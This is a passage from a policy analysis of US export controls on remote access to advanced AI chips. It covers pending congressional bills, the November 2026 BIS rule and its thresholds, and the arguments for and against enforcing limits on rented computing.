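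The gap would also be easy to exploit, because a provider could keep its Chinese customers by moving them from bare servers to a managed training service. IAPS recommends that the Senate Banking Committee close it by adding platform as a service to the definition, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. IAPS would keep the Senate version's limit to items on the Commerce Control List so that BIS would not gain power over ordinary software services.

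If the laboratory only sends questions to a finished American model, it is using software as a service, so the Senate bill again does not apply. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reads the second House bill as covering such services, and IAPS agrees that it appears to. The model is software under US jurisdiction, and the House bill does not require it to be on the Commerce Control List. If Commerce determined that using the model could pose a serious risk, BIS could require a licence before any foreign person used it, even though the weights never left the provider's servers.

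The first House bill is harder to apply here because a finished model would have had to be on the list, and no entry covered AI models when the House voted in September 2024. BIS could have argued that someone who queries a model also uses the listed chips it runs on, but that would have made nearly every chatbot user abroad a remote user of a controlled chip.

### The letter to Anthropic

In 2026 the Commerce Department tried to restrict two AI models without relying on any of these bills. The Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular transactions. According to IAPS, the letter required a licence to export, reexport or transfer the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world.

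The letter relied on end-use and end-user controls for military intelligence, not on a control list entry for AI models. It therefore set no technical threshold and did not specify which part of a model it controlled. It defined the restricted act as the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States". That phrase plainly covers sending someone the weights, but whether it covers answering a foreign customer's question from a server in the United States is much less clear. BIS had found in its 2014 opinion on cloud-based storefronts that a similar arrangement involved no export of software.

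IAPS infers that Anthropic took the letter to cover remote use, because the company shut off access at the application layer, where customers use the models. A company's caution is weak evidence of what the law means, since companies risk penalties if they misread an export control. IAPS also doubts that such a reading fits the government's current authority.

The second House bill would remove much of that doubt, because remote use of a model could then be controlled in its own right. This would give BIS part of the power over AI models that McCaul had sought openly in 2024 with the ENFORCE Act, although the bill's sponsors talked almost entirely about chips. No one in the January debate mentioned restricting foreigners' use of American models. IAPS does not see this as a reason to leave out software as a service. It argues that Congress could use the bill to state what BIS may and may not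 control, so that officials need not stretch rules written for military intelligence. The House text instead grants the power and leaves the limits to Commerce.

### The Cloud Security Act

On 26 June 2026 Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Cloud Security Act. The bill would let a cloud provider voluntarily tell Commerce if it suspects a Chinese customer of misusing its chips, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. Providers take a legal risk by reporting such suspicions because they generally may not disclose customers' content or records to the government.

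Moolenaar described the bill in stronger terms, saying in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip* (2026) that it "will require" cloud companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities. The rest of that press release, like Gottheimer's, describes only tools for flagging and reporting misuse. Ripon Advance's account of a know-your-customer mandate therefore matches Moolenaar's quotation better than it matches the sponsors' explanation of how the bill works.

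A provider can report only what it notices, so voluntary reporting does little about a customer such as Shenzhen University, which bought its access through an intermediary. A mandatory identity check would at least make the provider ask who was behind the account, though neither measure would make the rental illegal.

### Where the bills stand

The Senate received the second House bill on 13 January 2026 and sent it to the Banking Committee, which already had McCormick's bill. Both were still there in late June, when FDD Action endorsed them, and neither seems to have moved since. In November BIS issued its own rule on chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies. The Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) quotes Moolenaar welcoming the rule as "an important step".

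The most likely route for new chip controls is the defence bill that Congress passes every year, to which members attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). But the Remote Access Security Act does not appear to be among the export-control measures under discussion. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on an effort to add three such measures to the bill, apparently the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

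These bills mostly concern hardware. Mast's AI Overwatch Act, for example, would require the government to notify Congress before chips at least as capable as Nvidia's H20 are sold to adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Passing it could still leave BIS without the explicit authority over rentals that Lawler has sought since 2024.

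The Nvidia affair has made some kind of chip legislation more likely. Talking Points Memo reported on 24 November that many Republicans now expected a bill with tighter controls, possibly with enough votes to override a veto. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, as Lawler's first one did.

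## Can limits on rented computing be enforced? The November 2026 rule and the arguments

BIS acted on remote access before Congress did. On 16 November 2026 it released an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has had a chance to comment. It came into force three days later. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still change the details.

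### Who needs a licence

The main provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, is an end-use control, so whether a licence is needed depends on what the chips are for, wherever they are sent. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips must get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5. A foreign company with a Chinese ultimate parent counts as Chinese. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) specifies "direct or indirect" access, so a licence is still required if the computing is rented through a reseller.

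INF Tech's rental in Jakarta shows who would need a licence under the new rule. The server maker Aivres would have needed one to sell the racks to Indosat if it knew that Indosat had already lined up INF Tech as a customer. BIS's regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so Aivres could not have avoided the requirement by choosing not to ask. If Indosat had instead found INF Tech after the racks were running, Indosat would have needed the licence, because the rule also covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips.

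Data centres that already supplied this much computing to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot take back the chips in Jakarta, so its power over a company like Indosat depends on the company wanting to buy more chips.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion high there. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The exemption covers only this second requirement, so an American cloud company that wanted new chips to serve ByteDance in Malaysia would still need a licence under section 744.24.

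### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. A B200 does about 4,500 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. INF Tech's reported cluster is about seven times the threshold, and five of its 32 racks would exceed it. At the B200's rating, Datasection's 15,000 chips in Japan would be 45 times the threshold, and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would be 108 times the threshold.

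This threshold is low by the standards of AI training. Tan judges that INF Tech's cluster could fine-tune (adjust) an existing leading model but is orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. BIS defends the threshold by saying that this much computing can train or run advanced models. The claim about running them is easier to accept, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

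Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing at "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A provider therefore cannot always stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings.

It is less clear whether BIS counts each company's use separately or adds it together. Morrison Foerster refers to computing supplied to "companies", while the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) refers to "an entity". If the threshold applied to each Chinese company separately, a data centre could supply ten unrelated companies with 700 H100s each without needing a licence under section 744.24. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to address how BIS adds up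 use in its comments on the rule.

BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products an app shows its users. ByteDance depends on such a system for TikTok. The chips that run it can also train a language model, so a provider would have to know how its customer is using them. But Tan reports that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads.

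### What the rule leaves to Congress

Section 744.24 regulates the sale or transfer of a chip but does not treat rental as an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. McCaul and Gallagher went further in October 2023, when they asked for a licence requirement for the cloud service itself.

The biggest gap is inside the United States. BIS describes the control as covering data centres "wherever located", but the requirement applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer abroad. When Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company in Virginia, it does none of these things. ByteDance's reported rental of Oracle chips in the United States would therefore stay legal. Tan warned in May 2026 that closing only the overseas route would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American data centres. Both pending versions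 of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate such rentals, although the Senate bill covers only infrastructure as a service.

The rule's legal basis also looks weaker for chips already in place than for new ones. Export licences have long depended on what the buyer intends to do, so a condition on new chips is ordinary. When an existing data centre takes on a Chinese customer, no chips move. BIS can still call this a transfer, because its regulations define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A court might not agree that a new cloud customer changes a chip's end use, especially since BIS wrote in 2009 that a cloud provider ships nothing to its users. The rule also makes an assertion about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

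Such a case would be hard to bring. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on ECRA to skip prior notice and comment. The same section also exempts BIS from the usual law on judicial review of agency rules, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its powers under ECRA or violated the Constitution. The rule's unusual authorship might also come up. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. But Commerce issued the rule, and a court may not care who drafted it.

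This administration or a later one could withdraw the rule. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries. China responded with broad limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and the two governments then agreed to a truce. BIS suspended the subsidiary rule about six weeks after publishing it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

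The Remote Access Security Act would not prevent a repeat, because it would not require Commerce to use its new power. It would give Commerce authority over servers in the United States and a stronger position if its rules are challenged in court. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the House's support for the bill partly to a gap many perceive in BIS's authority. The November rule has narrowed that gap.

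### The case for limiting rentals

The basic argument is that a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on purchased chips, so a government that forbids the purchase for security reasons has the same reasons to restrict the rental. BIS lists the dangers as better weapons, cyber-espionage, sabotage of computer systems and disinformation. Tan accepts the argument but adds that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, still need chips on site. Renting is more than enough for training models and analysing intelligence.

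Rentals are also easier to stop than sales. A cloud company can close an account the same day, but US officials cannot switch off a chip that has already been sold to a buyer in China. This is a good reason to put the controls on providers, but a weaker reason to forbid rentals, since the government could allow them and still end them at any time.

Some evidence suggests that losing access would hurt Chinese AI companies. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast comes from unnamed sources, and under the actual rule Moonshot could still apply for a licence through its provider, rent below the threshold or turn to servers in the United States. The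 rule's effect would also be hard to separate from that of a simultaneous crackdown by American laboratories on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, which The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that if the United States strictly enforced limits on remote access, stopped smuggling and ended H200 sales to China, its lead in installed computing would rise from 6 times what Chinese firms can use to 12 times in 2027. The estimate combines all three measures, so it does not show how much limits on rentals would achieve alone.

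### Hidden customers

Tan points out that a provider may not know who its customers are. Shell companies can hide a customer's owners, virtual private networks can disguise its location, and a customer can divide its work among several clusters so that no single provider sees the total.

The best reply is that large clusters are hard to hide. A buyer of thousands of Blackwell chips needs a building, a power supply and usually a customer with a long contract, and journalists have found several such deals without any power to demand documents. BIS has also told exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. Enforcement is therefore more plausible against a company that wants 15,000 chips than against one that rents 7,000 H100s without a licence, 700 from each of ten unrelated providers. Slow connections between the sites would make it difficult to train one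 large model, but would matter much less for running finished models or many small experiments.

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, suggests that finding the customer is only part of the difficulty. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the company as suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. It is also at the centre of the scandal that led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Rhodium Group recounts reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and then delayed adding the company to the Entity List for months. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November. If those reports are right, officials suspected Megaspeed well before they acted.

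### Staff and compliance costs

BIS may not have enough people to enforce limits on rented computing. Tan cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS is already stretched by enforcing the hardware controls. McCaul's 2023 review described similar weaknesses.

Tan proposes that BIS examine only clusters big enough to train a leading model, and that providers run strict know-your-customer checks on companies tied to the Entity List. BIS did leave much of the checking to exporters and data centres, but it set its threshold far below Tan's. It will receive applications for clusters a seventh the size of INF Tech's, on top of those for ordinary shipments to the five named countries. Reviewing them case by case will take time, and BIS must also check whether applicants told the truth.

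Limits on rented computing will also burden companies that do nothing wrong. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects the House bill to require cloud companies to verify customers more thoroughly and document individual transactions. To identify its Chinese customers, a provider has to ask all its customers who owns them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating computing for Chinese companies from the rest, which would limit the operators' ability to move work to idle machines.

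The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group of American chip makers, made a related complaint that the AI Diffusion Rule would control mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA 2025). Section 744.24 largely avoids this objection because it has a size threshold and exempts recommender systems, but the objection still applies to the licence requirement for the five named countries. A Malaysian company that buys advanced chips to serve Malaysian hospitals needs its supplier to get a licence, while a nearby American competitor does not.

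### Would customers turn to Chinese chips?

Huang has argued that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American computing. Nvidia makes the same case about other countries, saying that broad access ties developers to American technology. Nvidia profits when more people use its chips, though its argument could still be right.

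China's government was pursuing self-reliance anyway. It has required Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips, and its response to the offer of H200s was lukewarm, according to Tan. Data-centre owners in Southeast Asia cannot easily switch to Chinese chips, because Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export. Huang's argument is therefore weak for the next year or two and stronger after that.

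Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 fit this pattern. If China struggles to expand its chip production, the United States would have 17 times as much computing as China under strict controls, and 5 times as much under a policy that steered Chinese renters to American cloud companies. If China succeeds, the ratios would be 5 under strict controls and 3 under the other policy. Strict controls produce a larger lead in both cases, but most of their benefit disappears if China succeeds. Huang claims that the controls themselves would make that success more likely, which the scenarios do not settle.

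### Intelligence, bargaining power and allies

Tan also points out that Washington benefits from letting Chinese firms rent. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so rentals may let it see some of China's AI development. Washington could also threaten to cut off access in a crisis, though Tan thinks it can use that threat only once.

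The intelligence argument is strongest for American providers and much weaker for INF Tech, whose chips belong to an Indonesian company. The November rule does not restrict servers in the United States, so it may even push Chinese customers to use them, and American agencies can learn more about those customers there. The bargaining argument can support either side, because a government that issues licences can offer them as well as refuse them. Rhodium Group notes that BIS issued the rule days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping, China's president, in Shenzhen.

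Tan expects foreign governments to object to American rules that govern infrastructure on their soil and will cost them revenue and business relationships. The rule already has this effect in Japan, a close ally that is not on the list of five risky countries. Datasection now needs American permission to keep serving Tencent if it wants to be sure of buying more chips. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

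Supporters of the rule can answer that the host countries want American chips and, for now, have few substitutes. That may be enough to secure their compliance. But BIS also needs foreign officials to help identify who owns a data centre's customers, and threats are a poor way to get willing help.

### Selling the H200 while limiting rentals

BIS eased its policy on H200 sales to China in January 2026, which complicates the case for limiting rentals. BIS (2026) said the change was necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

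Baker McKenzie lists the licence conditions. The total computing power of a product sold to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The seller must list remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other countries. The buyer must screen out prohibited remote users, such as military ones. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to pass the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence. So BIS was already using export licences to limit remote access ten months before the November rule.

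These conditions are detailed, but they depend heavily on promises by buyers in China, where American officials can do little to verify them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* finds that the sales policy creates enforcement problems of its own and gives China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have.

An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so a Chinese company that wants to use 1,000 H200s is above the new threshold. It can ask a seller to apply for a licence to ship them to Shanghai, or it can rent them in Malaysia from a provider that has a licence. BIS would review either licence application case by case. If the company wants its own Malaysian subsidiary to buy the chips, BIS will presume denial.

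The argument that China should not rent what it cannot buy still holds for Blackwell chips, which remain off limits, but not for the H200. BIS can defend requiring a licence for H200 rentals as a way to find out how much computing Chinese firms use abroad. But refusing the rental while approving the sale would make little sense on security grounds, because the rented chips would stay in Malaysia, where their owner could disconnect the customer if BIS changed its mind.
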